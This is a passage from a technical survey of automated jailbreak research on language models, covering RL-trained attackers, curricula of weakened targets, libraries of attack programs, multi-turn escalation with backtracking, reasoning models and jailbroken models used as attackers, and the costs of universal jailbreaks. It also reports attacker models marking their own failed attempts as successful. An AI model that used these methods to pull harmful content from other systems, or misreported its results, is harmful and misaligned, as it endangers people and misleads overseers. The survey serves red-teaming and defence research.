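$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\beta$ now sets how strongly the update favours the top scores. A positive weight makes a prompt more probable and a negative one makes it less so. GRPO, a standard method, instead subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

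| Reward | GRPO weight | Red-TTT, $\beta = 1$ | Red-TTT, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

GRPO also reinforces the second-best prompt, while Red-TTT with $\beta = 2$ makes that prompt less likely. The program raises $\beta$ over the rounds to narrow the search. Collapse does less damage here than in a general attacker because the added weights only have to work for one request.

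Hu, Li and colleagues tested three attackers on four targets with 200 HarmBench requests each. All three used Qwen2.5-7B. The first had no special preparation, the second (Jailbreak-R1) had already learned to jailbreak through reinforcement learning, and the third (ReNeLLM) followed a published procedure for rewriting requests. These are averages over the four targets:

| Attacker | One prompt | 120 prompts, fixed weights | 120 prompts, updated weights |
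|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |

Updating the weights helped in all twelve combinations and raised the average from 55.9% to 72.4%. Training beforehand and updating during the attack each improved the unprepared attacker by about 20 percentage points, and doing both added nearly the sum of the two gains. With fixed weights, however, the handwritten procedure beat the trained attacker, so training beforehand may largely substitute for techniques that people had already found.

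The reward and the final score both used HarmBench's classifier, but updating still did better when a Gemini model judged the unprepared attacker's replies. A bigger concern is that the gain depends on the settings. With the unprepared attacker on Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 66% with updates and 49% without. Switching to GRPO's weights lowered the 66% to 50%, and removing the stored prompts or using 40 prompts per round lowered it to 46%. The gains on other targets show that the chosen settings aren't specific to Llama, but with slightly different settings, the extra computation could bring no benefit.

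### A staircase of easier targets

An attacker with access to the target's weights can deal with rare successes by making the target easier at first. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, fine-tune a copy of the target to stop refusing, and store the change in its weights as $\Delta W$. They then build a series of targets with weights

$$W_k = W_0 + \frac{k}{K}\Delta W$$

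from $k = K$, which rarely refuses, down to $k = 0$, the original model. The attacker moves to the next target once its average reward passes a threshold. Checkpoint-GCG used the same idea to find suffixes. If the easiest target complies with 5% of prompts, a batch of 64 contains a success 96% of the time, and each later step only has to keep successes from becoming too rare.

Burzyński and colleagues compared this curriculum with training directly on the original target and with PRBO, which samples replies from a weakened target and adjusts the reward according to how likely the original target is to give those replies. The first test used four requests per target about dangerous substances. They chose requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in all of thousands of attempts. An attack counted as a success only if a single prompt and reply earned full marks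 on a strict rubric. The table shows success rates averaged over the four requests and three training runs.

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 0% | 45% |

The averages combine very different results. On Gemma without reasoning, the rate was 50% for one request and below 2% for two others, and some training runs never succeeded.

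In the second test, each attacker trained on eight requests and was then tested on 39 new ones. PRBO now did best, with 60.0% on Gemma and 62.8% on GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 44.2% and 54.3% for the curriculum. Direct training reached only 7.0% on Gemma but 56.4% on GPT-OSS-120B, slightly more than the curriculum. A likely reason is that the easier requests in the training set served as a curriculum themselves. Modified targets therefore seem most useful when an attacker needs an answer to one hard request and has no easier ones to practise on.

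Another cause of PRBO's failures on single requests was that its attacker model often kept refusing to write jailbreaks. Training the attacker not to refuse helped in only one of three runs on the request the researchers examined.

### A library of strategies

A written memory needs no training of the attacker's weights. AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2024 method, builds one in four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the reply.
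2. If a later attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a language model describes what changed. This description is the strategy.
3. The program stores the strategy with a vector that represents the reply to the weaker attempt.
4. After a new reply, it looks up the most similar stored replies and gives their strategies to the attacker model.

Suppose the toy model refused a plain request for a colour, and a story about a painter then scored higher. The program might store the strategy "put the request in a story whose character needs the answer" with the refusal. When the model later uses similar words to refuse to name an animal, the program retrieves this strategy, which PAIR would have had to find again, and the attacker model writes a story about a zookeeper.

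Other researchers have reported very different success rates for AutoDAN-Turbo. On HarmBench with Llama-3-8B as the target, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues reported 62%, while Hu, Li and colleagues, who counted only the final prompt for each request, reported 27.0%. With the same attacker model and number of attacker calls, AutoDAN-Turbo beat PAIR by 91.0% to 56.5% on GPT-4o and by 37.5% to 28.0% on Claude 3.5. The strategy library may explain that lead, but the methods also differ in other ways.

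AutoRedTeamer also reuses successful strategies. But a description such as "use a story" leaves out much of how an attack works, including how it searches and what it does after a refusal. EvoSynth stores attacks as code and revises that code in response to the target's replies. The agents in *Claudini* do similar work, but EvoSynth needs no gradients.

### RedDarwin's library of attack programs

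In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published jailbreaks into programs that an AI agent can run and edit. The agent, based on Kimi K3, revises one program, combines two, or writes a new one. It runs the result against four target models on 50 AdvBench requests, reads the full record, and tries to fix what went wrong. A program joins the library only if it beats the ones it came from. The agent can still read the records of failed programs, so it can avoid repeating them.

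To choose programs to combine, RedDarwin looks at how well their descendants did, not at their own success rates. For each program, it draws a number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\left(1 + \sum_c R(c),\; 1 + \sum_c \left(1 - R(c)\right)\right)$$

where $R(c)$ is the success rate of descendant $c$, and it favours programs with high draws. A program whose three descendants succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time has an average draw of 0.68. One with no descendants can draw any number from 0 to 1 with equal chance and would beat the first about a third of the time. A weak attack can therefore stay in use if one of its parts is valuable in combination.

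Revision improved 44 of the 47 programs and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack that encodes words as emoji rose from 0.5% to 60.5% when the agent kept the encoding but changed the task around it. Combinations of two programs beat the better of the two by 10.7 percentage points on average.

These rates come from the same requests and targets that guided the search. Ma and colleagues then froze the library and tested its best programs on 50 new requests from StrongREJECT. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each program.

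| Programs | Development requests and targets | New requests, same targets | New requests, three new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best originals | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Eleven best evolved | 92% | 85% | 65% |

On new targets, the evolved programs still did much better than the originals, so the library does transfer. But they dropped 20 percentage points while the originals hardly dropped at all, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the four development models. One evolved program fell from 96.5% in development to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another rose from 78% to 84%, so keeping several programs is safer than keeping only the best one.

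In a final test, an agent could choose, edit and combine programs, with at most ten queries to the target per request. It succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A smaller model from the GPT-5.6 family was among the development targets, which may have helped the agent against Sol. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak on Sol, which is consistent with this result because the agent could write a different attack for every request.

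To find out how much the library contributed, Ma and colleagues gave two agents different versions of it and tested them with 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Agent | Library | Success after one query | After ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | 20% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 47 originals | 10% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | Originals and evolved | 45% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | None | 10% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | Originals and evolved | 5% | 50% |

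A single request accounts for 5%, so only the larger gaps mean much. For Kimi, the evolved programs seem to add about as much as the originals did. Grok gained less from the same library and nothing on its first query. Both agents need feedback from the target to choose well from the library, and its usefulness depends on how well they choose.

### When the training pays

If preparation takes $T$ prompts and lowers the number needed per success from $c_0$ to $c_1$, it makes up for those prompts after $T/(c_0 - c_1)$ successes. Jailbreak-Zero generated 20,000 prompts per category to train its attacker. At the average success rates, plain DPO then lowered the number of prompts per success from 4.7 to 1.8. Not counting the fine-tuning itself, the training therefore makes up for its initial prompts after about 6,800 successes in a category. A developer who wants thousands of attacks as training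 data may need that many, but someone who wants one answer doesn't. About a fifth of the initial prompts already worked, so they were also useful as attacks.

RedDarwin's figure of ten queries per request also excludes preparation. Ma and colleagues evaluated 72 candidate programs on 50 requests and four targets, which takes at least 14,400 attack runs, not counting revisions. GPT-Red used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models. That much computation makes sense only for a company that will reuse the attacker to test and train many models. Red-TTT needs no preparation, but it uses up to 120 queries and 15 weight updates for each request.

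The saving also shrinks when the target changes. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Llama to refuse the prompts their attacker had found, retrained the attacker on the new model and repeated this once. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, still well above the 13.7% of the untrained one. But each round needed a new set of prompts and more fine-tuning, so training this kind of attacker has to save more effort than it takes before the developer's next update.

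## Multi-turn attackers and reasoning models

PAIR, TAP and Red-TTT learn from every refusal, but the target model reads each new prompt as if nothing had come before it. A multi-turn attacker keeps the target in a single conversation. At turn $t$, the target's reply is a sample from

$$p(y_t \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where the $x$'s are the attacker's messages and the $y$'s are the target's own replies. The chat template prevents users from writing in the model's turns, but a conversation lets them influence what the model writes there. Those replies then become context for the next one, so the attacker gets some of the benefit of prefilling without needing an API that allows it.

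An attacker facing the toy model that refuses to name a colour could ask for a story about a painter, then a description of her studio, and then the label on a tube of paint the model has mentioned. Only the last message comes close to the forbidden request, and it asks for a detail in the model's own story. A filter that checks each message separately might not block any of them.

Suppose a direct request succeeds 2% of the time, but the attacker can split it into three smaller steps that each succeed 80% of the time. The whole conversation then succeeds $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time. If the attacker can also backtrack, which means taking back a refused message and trying that step once more, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the conversation 88%. Backtracking also removes the refusal from the context, where it would probably make further refusals more likely.

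### Planning and backtracking

The best-known multi-turn attack, Crescendo, asks for slightly more at each turn. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker model. GPT-4 receives a description of the method and examples of successful conversations, writes an opening question, and bases each new message on the target's latest replies. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes the loop in a later implementation:

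1. The attacker model picks up something from the last reply and asks for a little more.
2. A judge rates from 0 to 1 how fully the reply meets the original request. A score above 0.8 ends the attack.
3. If the target refuses, the program can backtrack, at most twice per attack.
4. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after eight turns.

One run takes about ten queries. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports attacks on a model defended by circuit breakers, with ten turns and ten backtracks allowed. The judge counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, while earlier tests of the defence had found an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The 54.2% is uncertain because the judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

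GOAT, from *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), uses an attacker model whose instructions list known jailbreak techniques. Before each message, the model reasons about the target's last reply and chooses how to continue, so it can change technique mid-conversation rather than follow a fixed path of escalation.

ActorAttack, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), does most of its planning in advance. It collects people and things connected with the request, picks one as a starting point, and works out a chain of topics that leads from there to the goal. For the toy request, it might start from a painter, a paint shop or a gardener. The attacker model then drafts all the questions in a simulated conversation, where it also writes the target's likely replies. During the real conversation, the program can change the path if a judge finds that the replies aren't getting closer to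 the goal.

X-Teaming (2025) divides the work among several models. One plans the conversation, another writes the messages, and GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 to 5 and explains the score. If a message does badly, the program rewrites it with TextGrad, a method that uses written criticism in place of a gradient. According to *ATTCK-R* (2026), the default settings allow seven turns and up to four rewrites per turn, so one conversation can take 35 queries if the program tries every rewrite on the target.

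*X-Teaming* (2025) compares its system with Crescendo and ActorAttack on HarmBench, but notes that Crescendo's original code isn't public. Later papers' results for Crescendo therefore come from reimplementations with different limits and attacker models.

A multi-turn attacker doesn't have to read the target's replies. *SEMA* (2026) trains a model to write every message of a conversation in advance, with a reward that penalises drifting from the original request. It reports the highest single-attempt success rate among the attacks it compares. If this result holds up, adapting to the target's replies is less important than the designs of Crescendo, GOAT and X-Teaming suggest.

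### Do the turns themselves matter?

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to succeed, so a multi-turn attack could look better than a single prompt even if its earlier turns did nothing. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and credits the gradual build-up. But five independent attempts at 35% would succeed

$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88$$

of the time. The reported gain is no larger than one would expect from simply trying five times. Real repeated attempts would do somewhat worse than 88%, because some requests are harder than others, so the turns may still have helped. The two success rates alone can't show it.

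*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher success rate may come from better messages, better decisions about when to retry, or just a larger search budget. Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo, PAIR and TAP the same number of queries and scored every reply with the same judge. Overall, Crescendo did worse than the two single-turn attacks. They suggest that it originally succeeded because it used GPT-4 as the attacker, which was much stronger than most of the attacker models they used.

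However, Crescendo did better than PAIR and TAP on the more robust targets. The result on circuit breakers also suggests that conversations can get past some defences that stop single prompts. Best-of-N needed up to 10,000 samples per request for similar success against the same kind of defence, although the requests and judges were different.

*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing the conversation itself, varying two parts of ActorAttack on four target models. Adding starting points helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, as one would expect if each path were another chance to succeed. Removing the chain of reasoning that links the topics lowered the success rate substantially on all four models, so the order and content of the questions matter too.

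*MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same goals when each got one attempt. But a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the two sets differed in more than the number of turns. *M2S* (2025) rewrites multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, with the aim of keeping them effective while using fewer resources. To the extent that this works, the attack depends on what the conversation contains rather than on the target answering each part separately.

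The evidence suggests that extra attempts explain much of the advantage that papers report for multi-turn attacks, and that a well-ordered conversation also helps against some targets. To measure how much it helps, a study would have to use the same attacker model and number of replies for single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models should be well suited to planning a conversation because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. The target sees only the final message, so the attacker can keep its plan hidden. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether such a model needs any of the machinery described above to jailbreak a target.

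"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" tested four attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one set of instructions containing a harmful request, a list of persuasive strategies, and advice on escalating gradually and handling refusals. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, without a search program or further human help. Each conversation opened with "Hi!", and the target saw the original request only if the attacker stated it.

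The test had 70 requests in seven categories. Each of four attackers tried every request on each of nine targets for ten turns, which produced 25,200 replies. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 rated each reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A 5 required instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow, a stricter standard than in some other work. When the 2025 preprint of *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* rescored some of the replies on X-Teaming's scale, the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

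The judges agreed closely with the researchers' ratings of 100 replies but only moderately with one another on the exact score, which matters because only a 5 counted as success. Grok 3 also helped write the requests and was one of the targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score on at least one target | Average score of all replies | Refusals, out of 6,300 replies |
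|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped after succeeding, sometimes because it identified the answer as harmful and refused to continue. Gemini often sent the target a thank-you message and made no further requests. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more detail, which explains its higher average score. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or dropped its role and argued against the request.

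The attackers flattered the target or tried to build rapport in about 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. Most of their strategies came from their instructions. When Hagendorff and colleagues briefly told them to jailbreak the target without suggesting strategies, the attack didn't seem to work.

The instructions came from extensive testing, so someone with expertise had to write them. That weakens the researchers' claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. But anyone who obtains the instructions can reuse them, which is why the researchers withheld them from the published article.

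### What the 97.14% counts

The abstract reports an overall success rate of 97.14% "across all model combinations", or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets at any of the ten turns, so each request had 360 chances to succeed. The figure is therefore not the success rate of a typical attacker against a typical target.

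The rates for individual attackers and targets combine results in the same way. DeepSeek-R1's 90% is 63 of 70 requests, each with nine targets to try. The confidence intervals in the preprint also fit a sample of 70, not the 630 conversations that each attacker held. For the targets, a request counts if any of the four attackers succeeded:

| Target | Requests with a top score from at least one attacker |
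|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

The other two targets were Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. A pairing's success rate can't exceed the combined rate of either its attacker or its target. Every pairing with Qwen3 235B as the attacker therefore succeeded at most 12.9% of the time, and every pairing with Claude 4 Sonnet as the target succeeded at most 2.9% of the time. Together, these limits apply to twelve of the 36 pairings.

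The highest score in each conversation run by DeepSeek-R1, the best attacker, averaged 4.0 out of 5, so many conversations that missed the top score still produced clearly harmful text. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, but only 4.3% of the time. This control made one attempt per request on each target instead of 40, so part of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

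Hagendorff and colleagues also gave the same attacker instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score, and the average score was 0.885. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack's success. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one model tested on a small subset of the requests. Qwen3 235B, which does reason, also had an even lower average over the full set.

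The targets became much harder to jailbreak when the researchers added a fixed warning to every incoming message, telling the model to refuse if any earlier message had sought harm or escalated towards it. With the warning in place, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score on 5 of 900 messages. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the warning or measure how many harmless conversations the warning would disrupt.

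### Jailbroken models that attack other models

Safety-trained models often refuse to act as attackers. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) got around this by jailbreaking the attacker first. An experienced red-teamer talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it agreed to help, arguing that testing other models benefits safety. Putting this conversation at the start of the context made most other models they tested cooperate too. They call a model jailbroken this way a J2 attacker.

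In each J2 cycle, the attacker plans an approach, holds a conversation with the target, usually of three or six turns, then reads a judge's verdict and considers what went wrong. The record of each failure stays in the attacker's context for the next cycle. After ten failed cycles, the program clears these records and moves to another strategy.

The Scale AI team reported success rates against GPT-4o on HarmBench of 93.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the attacker and 91.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version of the paper added reasoning models as attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5% against GPT-4o on 200 requests, while the highest success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 60.5%, by OpenAI's o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro aren't reasoning models, so an attacker that gets feedback and many attempts doesn't need to be one to succeed.

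In the later version, each attacker could send up to 540 queries per request. It first chose its own strategy and then tried eight written by human experts, with up to ten cycles per strategy and six turns per cycle. But the attackers found almost nothing useful in the first cycle, before they had seen the target respond. If that is right, independent first attempts would also have failed, so the attackers must have learned from their failures. Reasoning models improved faster over the cycles than the others.

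Hagendorff and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was among the best attackers, but Kritz and colleagues couldn't use it at all in J2. It interpreted the request as an order to do the harmful thing itself, and refused. The introductory conversation Kritz and colleagues used was written for Claude, so a model that fails as an attacker with one set of instructions may succeed with another.

In early runs, the attackers judged their own attempts and often marked failed ones as successful. Kritz and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as the judge during the attack, then had o3 check its positive verdicts with a prompt that was not shown to the attackers.

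An attacker can also use a language model's reasoning to improve a prompt without holding a conversation. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) keeps the target string from gradient attacks but replaces the token swaps with written feedback. One model identifies what would make the target model more likely to begin its reply with that string, and another uses this feedback to make small changes to the attacker model's guidance. The attacker model then writes the actual prompt from that guidance, so a useful change can alter the prompt's whole approach.

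### The capability gap

If better models make better attackers but also harder targets, the outcome should depend on the difference between the two. Panfilov and colleagues measured this with scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. For an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$, each expressed as a fraction, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

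They then fitted a line for each target:

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = k\delta + b$$

The ASR here is the highest of four attacks (PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion attack called PAP) on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts each. The median line over the targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. It gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
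|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| 0.898 (human expert) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 0.898 (human expert) | 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.898 (human expert) | 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

The relation also held for models not used to fit it. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the success rates on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which scored higher than every attacker. Attackers needed a wider capability gap to reach the same success rate on Llama 3 models, and the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B resisted attacks far better than their scores predict. Heavy safety training can therefore protect a model from much more capable attackers.

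Panfilov and colleagues predict from the curve that human red-teamers will find fewer jailbreaks as models overtake them, and that each stronger open model will put older deployed systems at greater risk. The second prediction has better support because it concerns the kind of attacker they tested.

No people took part in the experiment. The human entry assumes that a person attacks as well as a language model with a score of 0.898, although people, unlike the attacking models in the experiment, can reuse a trick from one request to the next. The forecast also depends heavily on small differences near the top of the scale. Raising the target's score from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the predicted success rate from 11% to below 1%, and a few flawed test questions could cause much of a difference that size.

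Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the science and engineering parts, which is consistent with attackers relying more on persuasion than on general knowledge. However, the correlations were high for nearly every test, because capable models tend to do well on all of them.

When a model attacks a copy of itself, the gap is zero, so the relation predicts that the success rate will stay the same as models improve. In J2, Kritz and colleagues found that the measured rate rose over twelve months, by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. Newer models may have been more willing to cooperate or better at using feedback from failed attempts, neither of which MMLU-Pro measures.

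Results with a newer attacker also suggest that general capability alone isn't enough. In the RedDarwin tests, Kimi K3 did much better against Gemini 3.8 Flash with the library of attack programs than without it. The attacker and target were the same in both cases, so the capability gap between them can't explain the difference.

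## Costs, benchmarks and toolkits

Most attacks succeed more often with more attempts, so a success rate means little without the resources used to reach it. Compute can be measured in FLOPs, as Boreiko and colleagues did, or in the GPU hours a search takes. Queries to the target cost money, and a provider can limit them. Writing templates or training an attacker also takes development time, which papers often leave out of their headline figures, as RedDarwin's does.

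Exposure is the risk that the provider notices the attack and bans the account. The number of queries is only a rough measure of this risk, because near-identical messages are easier to spot than varied ones.

### How the cheapest attack changes

Suppose three attackers each want a closed model to answer one request. A graphics processor costs $2 an hour, and a query costs half a cent, including the cost of judging the response. The first attacker runs GCG on an open model for 1.8 hours, the time Chao and colleagues reported, then tries the resulting suffix on the closed model. One in five of these suffixes works there. The second uses PAIR, which takes about 121 queries per success (the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023). The attacker model adds another cent per query. The third sends 1,000 randomly altered copies of the request before one works.

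| Cost per success | GCG, then transfer | PAIR | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics-processor time | 9 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Queries to the target | 5 | 121 | 1,000 |
| Money | $18.03 | $1.82 | $5.00 |
| Accounts, if the provider bans each one after 50 queries | 1 | 3 | 20 |

PAIR costs the least money, but GCG is the best choice for someone with only one account. Repeated sampling needs the least development time, because a short script can alter the letters in the prompt.

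The ranking by cost also depends on the price per query and on whether GCG's suffixes transfer. If a query cost a tenth of a cent, repeated sampling would cost $1.00 and PAIR $1.33. At the original prices, GCG would cost about $0.90 per request, less than PAIR, if one transferred suffix worked on 20 requests. If no suffix transferred, as may happen with a newer closed model, GCG would fail no matter how much was spent.

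### Published costs

The table includes one study from each family of methods. The last row comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which priced a reusable jailbreak instead of a single answer. An empty cell means the table has no comparable figure, not that the cost was zero.

| Method and study | Target | Judge | Budget | Time | Money | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
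| Gradient search: GCG (Xiu and colleagues, 2025) | Llama-3 | Their own scorer | 300 steps | 23 minutes per success | | |
| Search on probabilities (Hayase and colleagues, 2024) | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Exact match | | | At most $0.10 per string | |
| Embedding noise (Dubey and colleagues, 2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | | Typically under a minute | | 1.8 per success |
| Repeated sampling (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Automated judge and people | 10,000 queries per request | | | Up to 6,000 per request for an ASR of 74% |
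| Attacker model: PAIR (Chao and colleagues, 2023) | Vicuna-13B | Llama Guard | 90 queries per request | 34 seconds | $0.03 | 10 per success, without failed requests |
| Fuzzing: TurboFuzzLLM (Goel and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier | 4,000 queries for 200 requests | | | 20.3 per success |
| Trained attacker: Jailbreak-Zero (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard | 20,000 training prompts per category | | | 9 per success, after training |
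| Multi-turn attacker: J2 (Kritz and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then o3 | 540 queries per request | | | |
| Combined templates (Timm and colleagues, 2026) | Grok 4.5 | Three GPT-5.4 mini scorers | 1,000 templates | | $58 per universal jailbreak | |

Readers can't use the rows to rank the methods, because the targets range from Vicuna to Grok 4.5 and the judges differ in strictness. Even the figures for one method can differ widely. Xiu and colleagues ran GCG in about ten minutes per request, less than a tenth of the 1.8 hours that Chao and colleagues reported. Xiu and colleagues used fewer steps, but that explains only part of the difference.

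### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI avoided much of this problem by running the same attacks on every model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them to work with any request. Of these, 23 contain the request itself, for instance as a gap in a document that the model has to fill in. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a persona, and 17 encode it or turn it into an image. The other six are fixed follow-up messages.

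These techniques combine into more than $10^8$ different attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 for each of the five areas. Testing everything on every request would have cost too much, so each attack went through three rounds, separately for each model and area:

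1. Try it on 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 others, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72, and call it universal if at least 54 succeed.

The first round saves many queries and rarely rejects an effective attack. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing the round, while one with a true success rate of 20% has about a 6% chance of passing.

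GPT-5.4 mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and an attack counted as successful only if its reply passed all three tests. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. These error rates are probably a little too low, because people relabelled only the replies on which they and the judge had disagreed, which could only increase agreement. Before the relabelling, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

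| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one area. The expert's attacks worked in several areas more often than the random ones did, but both sets mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model. Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in every other area Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3.

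### What the prices mean

The $58 is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so the whole search on Grok cost about $3,700. An attacker needs only one, and ten versions of the same trick are not ten separate chances to find it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one combination at a time and stops at the first that works:

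$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\left[8 + 95\,\bar{s}\right] \cdot \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \cdot r$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of a query, $\bar{s}$ is the average chance of passing the 8-request screen, and $|V|$ is the number of combinations. The weight $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both the screen and a confirmation test of 103 requests, and $r$ raises the cost if the successes are near-copies of one another. If a tenth of the combinations pass the screen, testing each combination takes 17.5 queries on average instead of 103.

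By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreaks on either model. The choice of measure can change which areas are cheapest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest area, at an average of $24, but the one-at-a-time estimate makes cyber more expensive than chemical, explosive, or radiological and nuclear threats. The announcement also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The full report contradicts this, since it counts jailbreaks that work in a single area and lists none for biology.

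The $14,200 is a statistical bound, not money anyone spent. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations are. The price is calculated from how long it would take to find one at that rate. The same figure appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, even though different providers set the four models' prices, so it looks like a common cap and can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break. The advertised gap of more than a hundredfold holds only between these two models and Grok, since the ratio for Gemini is about 51.

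### Why the results are a floor

FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies or uses its internals, including GCG, PAIR, TAP and most other methods with a search loop. Each combination used at most one encoding, and nobody tuned the expert's attacks to a particular model. Since the judge missed about a quarter of successful replies, some universal jailbreaks probably fell short of the threshold. A real attacker could therefore do better than these results, but would need similar tools to match the prices.

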